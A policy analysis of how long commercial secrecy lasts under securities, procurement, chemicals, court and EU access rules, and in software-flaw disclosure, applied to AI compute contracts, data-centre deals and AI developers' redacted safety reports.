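OpenAI had not sold shares to the public, so the terms of its computing contracts came out mainly through its suppliers. CoreWeave, which rents out data centres full of Nvidia chips, listed on the stock market in March 2025. In May it disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to pay it up to about $4 billion through April 2029, on top of a March agreement worth up to $11.9 billion. A further agreement in September brought the total to $22.4 billion.

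The May disclosure named OpenAI as the customer and gave an end date and a maximum price of $4 billion. A minimum would be more useful for judging pressure on OpenAI, because the maximum doesn't show how much OpenAI would owe if it bought less. Readers also can't convert the $4 billion into a number of chips without knowing the price and the type of chip.

Some information is missing because of how the filed contracts are structured. BamSEC's *CoreWeave Inc*, an index of the company's filings, has four entries for master services agreements of 14 to 18 pages. No title includes the customer's name, and each document opens with a notice that CoreWeave has left out terms it considers immaterial and treats as private. A master services agreement typically sets general rules, such as those on payment, confidentiality, liability and termination. The parties then put quantities, prices and delivery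 dates in separate order forms, so a supplier could publish the whole master agreement and reveal almost nothing about the next training run.

A leak revealed more about OpenAI's spending than these filings do. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, the journalist Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which the Financial Times verified. The accounts show costs of $34 billion, close to half of which OpenAI paid to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power.

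### How US redactions lost their expiry date

Until April 2019, a company that wanted to redact parts of a contract in a public filing first had to apply to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share sales. It sent the SEC the full text and an application that identified each redacted passage, explained how disclosure would cause harm and proposed a date for the secrecy to end. If SEC staff agreed, they issued a confidential treatment order, which protected the passages for a stated period, often as long as ten years. The company could apply to extend the order, and under a later short-form procedure it could ask for three, five or ten more years.

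When an order expired, the company lost its protection, but the SEC did not post the full contract. Someone had to request it under the Freedom of Information Act. The system had both an outside reviewer and a default end date.

In April 2019, the SEC stopped requiring the application for most contracts. Under Item 601(b)(10)(iv) of Regulation S-K, part of the SEC's disclosure rules for companies, a company now removes the terms itself, marks each gap and puts a notice on the first page. The removed terms must be immaterial, meaning roughly that a reasonable investor would not consider them important. At first, the rule also required that publishing the terms would likely cause competitive harm. The SEC later replaced this with an easier condition, that the company treats the information as private or confidential. BamSEC's list contains notices with both wordings.

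The rule sets no time limit on these redactions. The company does not have to renew them or restore the text when the contract ends. A chip price that Anthropic removed in October 2026 can still be hidden in 2046, after the chips have been scrapped.

SEC staff may still ask for the full text and the company's reasons for the redactions, and may require a new version if the reasons are weak. After the review, the company can ask the SEC to return or destroy the material. If the SEC does so, it has no copy for anyone to request later. If the SEC keeps a copy, the company's request for confidential treatment lapses after ten years unless renewed. Even after it lapses, ordinary exemptions could still block release.

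The change also made some of the old expiry dates less binding. In 2020, SEC staff guidance gave companies with an expiring order three options: file the full contract, seek an extension, or move to the 2019 rule. A company that chooses the third option can keep immaterial terms redacted with no end date, so a passage that was due to lose its protection in 2025 may never become public.

By contrast, the SEC limits how long its own correspondence stays secret. It publishes its letters to a company, along with the replies, no sooner than 20 business days after it finishes its review. For Anthropic's share offering, the earliest date is mid-December 2026. The letters may show whether staff questioned how the company described its computing commitments.

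The current test is also poorly suited to AI safety because it is meant to protect investors and so depends on what they would consider important. A cluster's delivery date might barely affect the value of a trillion-dollar company but could matter a great deal to a regulator who wants to know when a much larger training run becomes possible. Some of Anthropic's redactions are questionable even if only investors' interests count. Anthropic had to conclude that the revenue targets attached to $30 billion of Google's funding were immaterial, and that conclusion at least deserves an explanation.

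### Studies of redacted contracts

Researchers have studied the older system mainly to learn what secrecy costs investors. Verrecchia and Weber's *Redacted Disclosure* (2006) examined companies that asked the SEC to keep parts of their material contracts confidential. Redaction was associated with a wider gap between the prices at which traders would buy and sell a company's shares. Traders typically widen that gap when they fear the other side knows more than they do.

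Boone, Floros and Johnson found in *Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (2016) that nearly 40% of companies selling shares to the public for the first time redacted information from their registration filings. Those companies' share prices rose more on the first day, which means they had sold their shares for less than they might have. This suggests that many companies find secrecy worth paying for and don't redact only out of habit.

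Some redactions may hide bad news. Bao, Kim and Su tested for this in *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* (2022), using unusually heavy short selling of a company's shares as a sign that its managers knew something unfavourable. Companies with more short selling were more likely to request confidential treatment, and their requests tended to precede poorer results and a higher risk of a sudden fall in the share price. The link was stronger where outside monitoring was weaker.

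These are correlations, and companies that redact differ from others in many ways. For example, a firm with a risky new product has more to hide from rivals and is also more likely to disappoint. Still, the third study gives reason to worry about the 2019 rule. The companies in it had to send the SEC an unredacted contract and justify each redaction, yet some apparently still used the procedure to conceal trouble. Companies now decide first, on their own, what to redact. That will probably lead to more redactions, both to keep information from rivals and to conceal trouble. The SEC made the change to spare honest applicants a slow and costly procedure, and it does that too.

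Investors can limit their losses by paying less for shares in a company that hides its contracts. People who might suffer from a badly timed training run have no similar protection, so developers have little market incentive to publish the terms that matter to them.

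## How long do contracts paid for with public money stay secret?

Governments buy computing power for AI research and negotiate with data-centre developers over land, water and tax. The case for disclosing public contracts like these is stronger than for the private agreements that companies file with securities regulators. Taxpayers can't stop paying for a contract the government keeps secret, whereas shareholders can sell their shares in a company that hides its contracts. Governments also buy the same things repeatedly, so publishing one deal can lower the price of the next.

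The Center for Global Development's *The Principles on Commercial Transparency in Public Contracts* (2019) points out that the law does not usually treat a final contract as information that one side gave the other in confidence, because both sides agreed to it. Much of the text often repeats a tender document that was already public. A supplier therefore has to claim secrecy for particular passages rather than the whole contract.

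### Tests for redacting a public contract

The Open Contracting Partnership, which campaigns for governments to publish their contracts, consulted more than 70 experts and reviewed tenders in eight countries. Its *Mythbusting Confidentiality in Public Contracting* (2018) sets out five principles. An authority should redact as little as possible, publish everything that isn't legitimately sensitive, justify each redaction in detail, state how long the redacted information will stay sensitive, and publish it as soon as it stops being sensitive. California's SB 53 requires AI developers to do something close to the first three but leaves out the last two, which concern time.

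On this view, commercial information is legitimately sensitive only if disclosing it would cause the company real, more than trivial harm. Even then, authorities in some countries, including Britain, Australia and India, must consider whether the public interest favours disclosure. A British tribunal reviewed a contract for a waste incinerator in Gloucestershire this way, item by item. It let the county council withhold some details, including the project's expected rate of return and the capacity of the waste bunker, and ordered the release of nearly everything else.

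The Open Contracting Partnership found that most secrecy lasts either for the length of the contract or for 36 months, a period it calls "rather arbitrary". It accepts that trade secrets and detailed costings may stay sensitive for much longer.

The Center for Global Development, a think tank, turned similar ideas into a procedure. Its working group included people from the drug company GSK and the mining company Anglo American, so the result isn't only a campaigners' wish list. Whoever wants a redaction must show four things:

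1. Disclosure would probably cause significant financial harm to the contractor or the public agency.
2. That harm would in turn hurt the public.
3. Redaction would prevent it, which it can't if the information is available elsewhere.
4. The damage clearly outweighs the benefits of disclosure, including more competition for later contracts.

Suppose a government rents a cluster of AI chips and the supplier wants to hide the hourly price because rivals would undercut it. The supplier would lose money, but its claim would fail at the second step because the public would gain from the lower bids. The claim might succeed if publication would stop the supplier from giving discounts at all. Drug companies argue that if rich countries could see the prices that poor countries pay, they would demand the same prices and the discounts would end (Forstater 2018, *Myths, Challenges, and (Maybe?) a Consensus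 around Commercial Confidentiality in Government Contracts*). A chip maker that gives universities a low price could make a similar argument.

The Center for Global Development suggests giving each approved redaction a time limit, either the end of the contract or a set period afterwards. The limit would be recorded in the contract database so that software can flag a redaction once it has expired. A similar system would be easy to set up for AI safety reports. An auditor, ombudsman or legislature should examine the contract more closely while the text stays hidden.

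Even countries that publish contracts by default keep some commercial information back; Forstater lists Georgia, Slovakia, Ukraine, Chile and Colombia as examples. Ukrainian law bars suppliers from hiding prices or technical specifications, but the Open Contracting Partnership notes in passing that some information is withheld as commercially sensitive in 85% of the country's open tenders. Publishing by default seems to affect what companies can hide more than how often they hide something.

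### Collusion, fewer bids and lost innovation

Opponents of disclosure worry most about cartels. Companies that have secretly agreed to share out contracts need to check that no member is cheating, and published prices let them do it. The Open Contracting Partnership counters that disclosure shortens the life of cartels, but its evidence is thin. It cites one study of cartels that the European Commission had prosecuted, but the information disclosed in that study was sales by product or region, which accounting standards required, rather than published contracts. It also cites work on Japanese auctions with minimum prices, but the explanation it gives depends on having a minimum price, not on publishing it.

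A well-known Danish case suggests that publishing prices can raise them. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms actually charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to increase competition. The economists Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard found that prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year, probably because each producer could now see what the others charged. The market had few sellers, the product was standard and the published prices were recent. Large-scale AI computing has at least the first of these features. Delaying the publication of unit prices by a year or two would make them much less useful for policing a cartel, so the Danish case supports a short confidentiality period better than a permanent one.

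Published data can also expose collusion. In Bogotá, analysis of open records on the city's school meals showed that a group of firms had pushed up the price of fruit and vegetables by 45%. The number of suppliers later rose from 14 to 46. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, advises governments to hide bidders' identities until the contract is awarded. This withholds the names when a cartel would find them most useful, and the public loses little by waiting.

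The evidence on the number of bidders is better but still incomplete. A study of 3.5 million European procurement records found that each extra item of published information was associated with a 0.4% to 0.7% lower risk of a tender attracting only one bid. Contracts with a single bidder cost about 7% more. The link between publication and bidding is a correlation, and the Open Contracting Partnership's *#Busted* describes the published information as information about tenders, so part of the effect may come from advertising contracts properly rather than from publishing signed ones.

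Mandatory publication of contracts didn't drive suppliers away in Slovakia, which is the usual example of a country where publication attracted bidders. The average number of bids per tender rose from 1.6 in 2010 to 3.7 in 2014 according to the Open Contracting Partnership, and from 2.3 in 2009 to 3.6 in 2013 according to the Center for Global Development. Some of that rise may be due to electronic bidding, which Slovakia introduced as part of the same reforms and which makes it easier to bid whether or not the contract is later published.

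Transparency might deter suppliers when the government needs them more than they need its business. A ministry that wants the newest AI chips has very few sellers to choose from, and those sellers have plenty of private customers. Several people told the Partnership that a company that dislikes transparency need not bid, but that answer suits a contract for school meals better than one for chips.

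Both sides rely mainly on reasoning in their arguments about innovation. A company has less incentive to invent a better way of doing a job if competitors can copy it from the published contract. The Open Contracting Partnership looked for contractors harmed because an authority published something they considered sensitive, and found none. This is only mildly reassuring, since a firm that loses a bid can rarely trace the loss to one document. The Center for Global Development's practical answer is to write contracts around results. A contract for a supercomputer could specify its speed and how often it may be out of service without describing how the supplier cools it.

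### Australia's test and public list

Under Australia's federal procurement rules, the terms of a contract stop being confidential once an agency awards it, unless the contract identifies specific information that must stay secret. The Australian Department of Finance's *Confidentiality throughout the Procurement Cycle* lists four conditions, all of which a confidentiality claim must meet. The supplier must identify the specific information. The information must be commercially sensitive and not generally known. Disclosure must cause "unreasonable detriment" to its owner or someone else. And the supplier must have provided the information on the understanding that it would stay confidential.

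In the department's examples, an original method of delivering a service, known to only a few employees, can qualify as confidential. The total price doesn't qualify, because it doesn't reveal the supplier's costs or profit margin. Targets for the quality of service don't qualify either, and prices for individual items usually don't unless they would expose profit margins or special discounts. If the agency rejects a confidentiality claim, the supplier can offer more evidence or withdraw, and the agency may turn to the next bidder.

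The Australian Department of Finance says confidentiality should last only as long as the information remains sensitive, and generally not for an unlimited period. The contract can set the length, and agencies can negotiate an earlier end if the information stops being sensitive. In *Meeting the Senate Order for Entity Contracts (RMG 403)*, the department tells agencies to review old classifications while a contract is running.

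Since 2001 an Australian Senate order has required ministers to confirm that their agencies have published lists of contracts worth A$100,000 or more. The lists come out twice a year and show the supplier, the value, the dates, whether the contract has confidentiality clauses and the reasons for them. They don't have to show when the confidentiality ends. The order is still in use, and the Parliamentary Workplace Support Service's *Murray Motion Senate Order on entity contracts* covers the 2025 calendar year.

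After the lists began, the share of listed contracts reported to have confidentiality provisions fell from 9.7% in 2009 to 4.1% in 2017, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Senate Order for Departmental and Entity Contracts (Financial Year 2016–17 Compliance)*. But agencies didn't get much better at applying the test. The auditors examined 46 contracts that four agencies had reported as confidential. In 60% of them, the confidentiality clauses broke the guidance, and another 26% had no specific confidentiality clause. The sample wasn't representative of the whole government, but the office had found a similar rate in a larger sample of 101 contracts in 2014, with misuse and misreporting together accounting for 80%.

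Counting contracts can also understate how much spending is confidential. The Department of Home Affairs reported only 18 of its 2,198 contracts as confidential, less than 1%, but they made up 32% of the total value. One large computing contract could have the same effect in a science ministry.

That was the last of 20 audits. Since July 2017 the head of each agency has had to give an assurance that its listed contracts contain no inappropriate confidentiality clauses, but none of the audits tested contracts signed under that requirement. The earlier results suggest that someone should test them.

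Rules in force since 17 November 2025 make it easier for Australian officials to share confidential bids with each other. The Australian Department of Finance's *Sharing confidential information* (2025) explains that tender documents should warn bidders that one agency may pass their submissions to another for research, regulation or policy work. Bidders can't veto this, but the receiving agency may not use the information to compete commercially. An AI regulator could therefore see the bids for a public supercomputer while they are still confidential.

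### Britain's schedule of secrets

The UK government's *The Transparency of Suppliers and Government to the Public* tells central departments to disclose contract information by default. They should release prices, performance measures and plans for dealing with poor performance. A supplier can normally keep secret how it calculated its price, proprietary details of its technical solution and its plans for making a profit.

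Standard British government contracts put the time limit in a schedule of commercially sensitive information, which has a table listing each item and its "duration of confidentiality". The parties fill it in when they sign, and are asked to state, where possible, when each item will stop being sensitive. This is the closest any of the three countries comes to setting a confidentiality period for each passage. A compute contract could keep the delivery dates confidential for six months, the unit price for two years and the design of the physical security for the life of the building.

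Even for information listed in the table, the department promises only to try to apply the relevant exemption if someone makes a freedom-of-information request, and it may still have to release the text early. The schedule also doesn't require the department to publish anything when the period ends. The Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees the law, has advised authorities to agree with the contractor on a timetable for releasing information, which would fill that gap.

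Since 24 February 2025, the Procurement Act 2023 has generally required an authority that signs a contract worth more than £5 million to publish a copy within 90 days. The authority may withhold commercial information only if it is a trade secret or publishing it would probably damage someone's commercial interests, and only if there is an overriding public interest in withholding it. The authority therefore has to justify secrecy, as the Center for Global Development recommends. But the Act sets no date for publishing the redacted text, so a reader who wants it has to request it and argue about whether the redaction is still justified.

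British experience also suggests that some prices need no secrecy. Google and Amazon have listed cloud services with prices in G-Cloud, a public catalogue for government buyers, according to the Open Contracting Partnership. But large customers negotiate discounts from list prices, and suppliers want to keep those discounts secret.

### America's ten-year designation

US agencies publish basic data about the contracts they award, but anyone who wants the full text usually has to request it under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 of the Act protects trade secrets and privileged or confidential "commercial or financial information obtained from a person". For decades, courts generally treated information a company had to hand over as confidential only if disclosing it would substantially harm the company's competitive position or make it harder for the government to get such information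 in future.

In June 2019 the Supreme Court abandoned that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked how much each shop in the country received from the federal food-stamp programme. The court held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy, so companies no longer had to show substantial competitive harm. Three justices would still have required some genuine harm.

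The ruling removed a rough time limit on secrecy. Under the old test, a request that failed in one year could succeed five years later, because harm to a company's competitive position fades as prices change and products go out of date. The new test depends on whether the company keeps the information private, which it can do for as long as it likes, even after the information has lost its value.

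A 2016 amendment to the Freedom of Information Act partly restores the link between secrecy and harm. An agency may withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. In 2022, a federal appeals court in New York held that the interests protected by Exemption 4 are the commercial or financial interests of the company that submitted the information. Someone asking for ten-year-old chip prices could still argue that disclosure would no longer harm those interests.

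Companies can mark the parts of a submission they consider confidential. Under a 1987 executive order, agencies must normally warn the company before releasing marked material, so that it can object. The order also allows agencies to let the markings expire. At the Justice and Commerce Departments, they expire ten years after submission unless the company requests and justifies a longer period.

The Commerce Department's rule applies across the department, so it covers material that AI developers send to its testing centre, formerly known as CAISI. If a developer submitted a description of its safeguards in November 2026 and marked it confidential, the designation would lapse in November 2036. As with the SEC's similar ten-year limit, the lapse would not by itself release the document. Officials who received a request for it would still have to notify the developer if they had reason to think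 Exemption 4 might apply.

The rule doesn't cover the centre's own test scores, because the government produced them rather than obtaining them from a company. A score that revealed something the developer had submitted could still be covered. If the testing takes place under a cooperative research agreement, a type of contract between federal laboratories and outside partners, a different law allows the laboratory to protect commercially valuable results for up to five years, half the period for company submissions.

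| | Australia | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government publishes unasked | Lists of contracts worth A$100,000 or more | A copy of most contracts above £5 million, within 90 days | Basic award data |
| Main test for commercial secrecy | Specific, sensitive, harmful to disclose, given in confidence | Trade secret or probable commercial harm, plus an overriding public interest | Company keeps it private; foreseeable harm from disclosure |
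| Confidentiality period | As long as the information is sensitive, generally not unlimited | Parties can enter a duration for each item | Company's designation lapses after 10 years unless extended |
| What happens at the end | Agency may release the text | Text may be released on request | Text may be released on request |

### Public money for AI computing

India's government kept the prices in its first round of bidding for AI computing secret only while the bids were sealed. Its IndiaAI Mission asked companies to bid to supply AI chips that researchers and start-ups could rent at a subsidised rate. The government took the lowest bid for each type of chip and invited the other bidders to match it. In January 2025 it announced the result, which covered 18,693 chips at an average of about 116 rupees (roughly $1.30) an hour.

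Suppliers came back for a second round, and by the end of May 2025 the total had passed 34,000 chips. This is hard to reconcile with the fear that published prices deter bidders, although the prospect of subsidised customers was a strong attraction. Inviting all bidders to match the lowest price could weaken their incentive to bid low in later rounds. Buyers should watch for this kind of problem, given the Danish concrete case.

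The United States disclosed much less about a larger project. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced a partnership with the chip maker AMD, worth about $1 billion, to build two AI supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The companies would supply the machines and capital, the department would host them, and both sides would share the computing power. The department named the machines and gave approximate delivery dates, but did not disclose how the $1 billion was divided between public and private money or how much machine time each side would get. It set no date for disclosing either figure.

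The division of machine time would probably not qualify as confidential under the Australian test, because it reveals nothing about AMD's costs. Taxpayers also need to know it to judge the deal. Who can use a public machine to train models, and for how many hours, also matters for AI policy.

### Data-centre agreements with local governments

A developer looking for a data-centre site often asks local officials to sign a non-disclosure agreement before it will discuss land, electricity or tax breaks. It may negotiate through a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name and give the project a code name. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, looked into 31 Virginia localities with existing or proposed data centres and reported in 2025 that 25 of them had signed such agreements.

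Secrecy is fair early on, because the price goes up if landowners learn that a rich technology company wants their fields. The Open Contracting Partnership accepts land speculation as a possible ground for withholding planning information. This reason no longer applies once the developer has bought the land or an option on it, but a confidentiality agreement can last for years after that.

In Pima County, Arizona, officials signed an agreement in 2024 covering Project Blue, a large data centre planned for 290 acres near Tucson. In June 2025 the county's elected supervisors voted three to two to sell and rezone the land, before the public had been told which company would use the building. The next month local reporters found a county memo from 2023 that named Amazon Web Services. The name had stayed out of public view for about two years, including during the supervisors' vote. The developer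 needed Tucson to annex the site so that it could get water, but in August, after crowded public meetings about water and electricity, the city council voted unanimously against annexation.

Secrecy can also cover a data centre's operations. In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, sued to stop a newspaper from obtaining figures on Google's water use, arguing that they were a trade secret. The city gave up after 13 months and released ten years of records, which showed that Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water. Google kept operating there after the release, so it is unclear what harm the secrecy had been preventing.

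A non-disclosure agreement can't override a public-records law. But officials can still refuse a records request because of one and leave a court to decide, as those in The Dalles did, and that takes longer than most planning decisions. Bills filed for 2026 legislative sessions, including Florida's SB 484, therefore proposed to ban the agreements for data centres. Florida already had a milder rule in its law on economic-development records, which has long let a company keep its plans to move or expand confidential for 12 months, and for up to 12 more if it is still actively considering the project.

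A ban is simpler to enforce, but some developers would probably delay talking to officials until they had secured the land. The Florida limit leaves room for early negotiations and is short compared with the other systems described above. Even so, 24 months of secrecy would have lasted through the Pima County vote. The deadline could instead be tied to the decision. For example, requiring publication of the company's name and expected water and power use 60 days before any vote would have informed residents while the supervisors could still act on the information.

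## What happens when business secrets expire by rule?

Most rules on commercial secrets let the company that owns a secret decide when its confidentiality ends. Florida's 24-month limit is one of a few exceptions. US chemicals law gives most confidentiality claims ten years. A Delaware court presumes that business information is stale after three years, and the European Union's highest court presumes the same after five. People who find flaws in software usually give the manufacturer 45 to 90 days before publishing them.

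### Ten years for chemical secrets

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) requires companies to give the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) information about the chemicals they make or import. Companies can claim some of this information as confidential. In June 2016 Congress limited most new claims to ten years, so the first ones reached their limit on 22 June 2026.

The law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, requires a company to make its claim when it submits the information. The company must state that it protects the information, that no other federal law requires disclosure, that disclosure would probably do substantial harm to its competitive position, and that rivals couldn't easily discover the secret by reverse engineering. A claim can then be renewed in three steps:

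1. EPA warns the company at least 60 days before the claim expires.
2. The company asks for an extension at least 30 days before expiry and explains why it still needs one.
3. EPA decides by the expiry date and either refuses or grants up to ten more years.

There is no limit on the number of extensions.

If a company does nothing, its confidentiality claim expires and EPA may publish the information without further warning. According to EPA's *CBI Claim Expiration*, a company also cannot use an extension request to revive a claim that EPA has denied or the company has withdrawn.

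If EPA sends its warning late or doesn't finish reviewing a request in time, however, it keeps the information secret until it has caught up, according to its *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026). (CBI is confidential business information.) This protects companies from losing a secret through an official's mistake, but it also lets a staff shortage prolong secrecy.

EPA is short of staff. *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), by Beveridge & Diamond, a law firm with clients in the chemicals industry, reports that the agency keeps falling further behind its legal deadlines and that its 2027 budget request would cut about 61 full-time posts from TSCA work. EPA (2026) released its first list of expiring claims on 24 April, 59 days before the first expiry date. Unless it had already written to the companies concerned, it missed the 60-day notice deadline for the earliest claims by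 a day.

That first list covered only claims due to expire by the end of July. Steptoe's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation* reports that EPA expects expiry to affect several thousand submissions by the end of 2027. It isn't yet clear how many claims companies have renewed or how much EPA has released. The figures in EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* stop at April 2025, more than a year before any claim expired.

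Those figures do show how EPA treats new claims. It had made 10,693 final decisions since 2016. It approved the whole claim in 6,483 cases (61%), refused the whole claim in 3,042 (28%) and approved part of the claim in the rest. Companies therefore lost at least part of their claim in almost two-fifths of cases. Renewals may fare better, because companies won't apply to renew secrets they have forgotten or no longer care about. EPA's table lists 17,364 cases as still waiting, but its other totals imply about 7,500.

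EPA has to review every renewal request, whereas for most types of new claim it can check a sample of a quarter. But the review could be shallow, because for anything except a chemical's identity, a company may rely on the justification it gave ten years earlier. A 2016 argument about competition is weak evidence that disclosure would still do harm in 2026. EPA advises companies that write a new justification to address why they need another ten years. That is the right question, but companies can avoid it by relying on the old justification.

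The larger gap is that the time limit exempts seven kinds of information, including manufacturing processes, sales information, the names of suppliers and customers, and production volumes. Companies don't normally have to justify keeping this information confidential, either. If lawmakers copied this list into a rule for AI, it would exempt training methods, the names of chip suppliers and probably the amount of computing power a developer had bought. Those make up most of what AI companies now redact, so the ten-year limit would cover little of it.

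TSCA is much stricter about safety studies. Once a chemical is on the market, a company can't claim commercial confidentiality to stop EPA from releasing a health and safety study of it. EPA may still withhold the parts that reveal how to make the chemical or the proportions of a mixture. The equivalent for AI would be to publish a model's safety evaluation when the model is released, with no confidentiality period, and withhold only the parts that reveal the training method.

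A ban can also end secrecy early. If EPA bans or phases out a chemical, the law presumes that information about it is no longer confidential, with exceptions for uses that remain legal. The manufacturer has 30 days after EPA's notice to argue for continued secrecy or a delay. This makes sense because a banned product has little commercial future in the country and people exposed to it need to know more.

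Several companies may claim the same chemical identity as confidential in different years. EPA's *Expiration and Extension of Confidential Business Information (CBI) Claims* (2026) explains that the ten years run from the first approved claim, whoever made it, and that later submissions don't restart the clock. AI reports would also involve repeated claims, since Anthropic may redact the same fact in each edition of its risk report. If every edition started a new confidentiality period, that fact would never become public.

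Some people can see the information before its confidentiality expires, including state officials who enforce related laws and doctors treating someone who may have been exposed. In an emergency, a doctor or firefighter can get it first and sign a confidentiality agreement afterwards. Companies still resist wider access. In December 2025 a federal court ordered EPA to give environmental groups unredacted notices about new chemicals, with limits on how the groups could use them. The chemical company Arkema sued to stop the release of its notices, and the deadline moved from March to late July 2026.

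### Delaware's three-year presumption

Many large American companies register in Delaware, and its Court of Chancery hears many of their disputes, so the court's files contain forecasts, contracts and lists of investors. These papers are public unless a party shows that it has kept the information confidential, that nobody can get it elsewhere, that disclosure would cause a particular harm, and that this harm outweighs the public's interest. The party must also persuade the court to extend the secrecy.

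The court applied these rules to SpaceX's finances in January 2026. In *Leo Investments v. Tomales Bay Capital*, a Hong Kong company had sued a fund that invested in SpaceX. After the trial, the fund asked to keep two exhibits confidential, and SpaceX, which wasn't a party to the case, asked the same for two others. The news organisation ProPublica opposed both requests. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Addressing Motions for Continued Confidential Treatment* addresses each exhibit separately.

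The fund's exhibits named its investors. The fund argued that it took great care to hide their identities, that publication would damage their trust, and that companies might hesitate to accept its money. The judge found this circular, since the fund was in effect arguing that the names should be secret because they had been secret. He also doubted that the fund had been so careful, because the man who ran it had told a friend in China about a $50 million cheque from Leo while looking for more investors. The fund had to file both exhibits publicly, apart from details such as social security numbers.

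SpaceX's main exhibit was a financial model covering 2012 to 2027. ProPublica asked only for the years up to 2020. SpaceX replied that the figures were competitively sensitive, but the judge read the court's rules to mean that three years of confidentiality removes the potential harm. On that reading, older information is "presumptively stale" and has no competitive value, so SpaceX had to publish the figures up to 2020.

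In the last exhibit, SpaceX had blacked out the words "Launch" and "Satellite" in the labels for its two kinds of revenue. The judge restored both words but let SpaceX keep a short commentary secret because it made sense only alongside forecasts that ProPublica hadn't requested.

The judge measured the age of SpaceX's model from the years its figures described. Under that approach, parts of a long compute contract would become stale at different times. By 2030, the number of chips a supplier delivered in 2026 would look stale, but a minimum payment due in 2036 would not. ProPublica avoided the harder question of whether an old forecast about a future year can go stale. The competitive value of such a forecast depends on how much the company has since changed its plans, which outsiders can't easily tell.

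The judge had also cited the investor lists and the financial model in his decision, which counted against secrecy because the public's right to see a document is strongest when a judge has relied on it. A regulator that relied on a redacted safety report to allow an AI model's release would be in a similar position, although the Delaware rule applies only to court papers.

This approach isn't new, since the order cites decisions from 2016 and 2017 that treated old information the same way. But the result in *Leo* also depended on ProPublica having the money and patience to oppose the requests. The burden of proof would have been the same if nobody had opposed them, but the judge may well have looked less closely at two blacked-out words.

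### Thirty years and five years in the European Union

EU Regulation 1049/2001 gives the public a right to see documents held by the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. An institution can refuse access only for as long as the contents justify it, and normally for no more than 30 years. But refusals that protect privacy, commercial interests or the most sensitive security documents can continue after that "if necessary". The 30-year limit is therefore not firm for commercial interests, the exception that matters most to companies. Companies don't have to apply for an extension, because the institution decides whether a document still needs protection when somebody asks for it.

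Judges have set a much shorter period for business secrets. In *Evonik Degussa v Commission*, decided in March 2017, the European Commission wanted to publish a fuller version of its decision against a hydrogen peroxide cartel. Evonik, a cartel member that had confessed in return for leniency, objected. The Court of Justice held that business information at least five years old is normally historical and no longer secret, unless the company shows that the information is still an essential part of its commercial position. Evonik had not shown this.

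The Court of Justice of the European Union repeated the rule in its *Baumeister* judgment (2018). A German investor who had lost money in a Ponzi scheme had asked the financial regulator for its files on the company responsible, and the regulator had refused. The Court ruled that a regulator's files are not all confidential and that business secrets generally lose their protection after five years (*Press Release No 86/18*, 2018). According to the passage quoted by Courthouse News, a company that still wants secrecy has to prove that its case is exceptional.

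The five-year presumption in *Baumeister* applies only to information that is secret because of its commercial value. It does not cover information kept secret for other reasons, such as protecting the methods a regulator uses to supervise banks. An AI developer could not be made to reveal a successful jailbreak under this presumption after five years, because the danger of misuse has nothing to do with the developer's commercial position. The developer would have more trouble keeping a five-year-old price for computing power secret.

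The two presumptions are similar, but Delaware's is shorter, and EU courts have been more explicit about how a company can overcome the EU's. Five years is also a long time in AI. In December 2026, a five-year limit would release information from 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

Enforcing the presumption can also take years. The Commission rejected Evonik's objections in 2012, and the Court of Justice ruled almost five years later. By then, even information that was new when the dispute began would have been close to losing its protection. Under the EU AI Act, the regulator might also delete a developer's file before the five years are up.

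### Ninety days for software flaws

Keeping a software flaw secret protects users at first, because the manufacturer needs time to write a patch. But an attacker may find the same flaw independently, and users who don't know about it can't protect themselves. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for serious flaws in Google's and other companies' software, gave this as a reason for setting disclosure deadlines. Researchers can't tell whether an attacker already knows about a flaw, but this happens often enough that they have to plan for it.

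Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the manufacturer and sets a date for publishing the details. The CERT Coordination Center, a US body that handles such reports, normally allows 45 days. Project Zero allows 90. The main terms in Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* work as follows:

| What happens | When Project Zero publishes the details |
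|---|---|
| The manufacturer fixes the flaw within 90 days | 30 days after the fix |
| There is no fix after 90 days and none is about to arrive | At 90 days |
| The manufacturer fixes it during a short grace period after day 90 | 120 days after the report |
| Attackers are already using the flaw | At 7 days if there is no fix; otherwise 30 days after the fix |

The extra 30 days give users time to install the patch. Apart from the grace period, a manufacturer gets more time only by releasing a fix. Under TSCA, by contrast, a company can get an extension by explaining that publication would be harmful.

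Project Zero has adjusted these terms several times. It used to publish details once a flaw was fixed, but in January 2020 it began waiting the full 90 days regardless of when the flaw was fixed. Security Magazine reported that the aim was to encourage more thorough patches and give users longer to install them. If a patch turned out to be incomplete, Project Zero would add the new details to the old report without setting another deadline, so a manufacturer couldn't gain time by releasing a poor fix.

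At the time of the 2020 change, Google reported that manufacturers had fixed 97.7% of the flaws before the deadline. Project Zero later found that fixes took an average of 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Some of that improvement probably has other causes, since customers also press manufacturers to fix flaws quickly. Project Zero deals mostly with large companies, and a volunteer who maintains a small program may find 90 days much harder to meet.

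Willis (2025), a member of Project Zero, announced a trial in July 2025 in which the team would name the manufacturer and the product within about a week of reporting a flaw, along with the date when the 90 days run out. The technical details stay secret until then. Companies that build the affected software into their own products can prepare for a patch, and anybody can check later whether Project Zero kept to its date. None of the AI redactions described earlier comes with a notice like this, because none of them has an end date.

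In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) expressed mixed feelings about the trial. The notice doesn't show how serious the flaw is, so it could alarm customers for no good reason. Google also competes with some of the companies it names.

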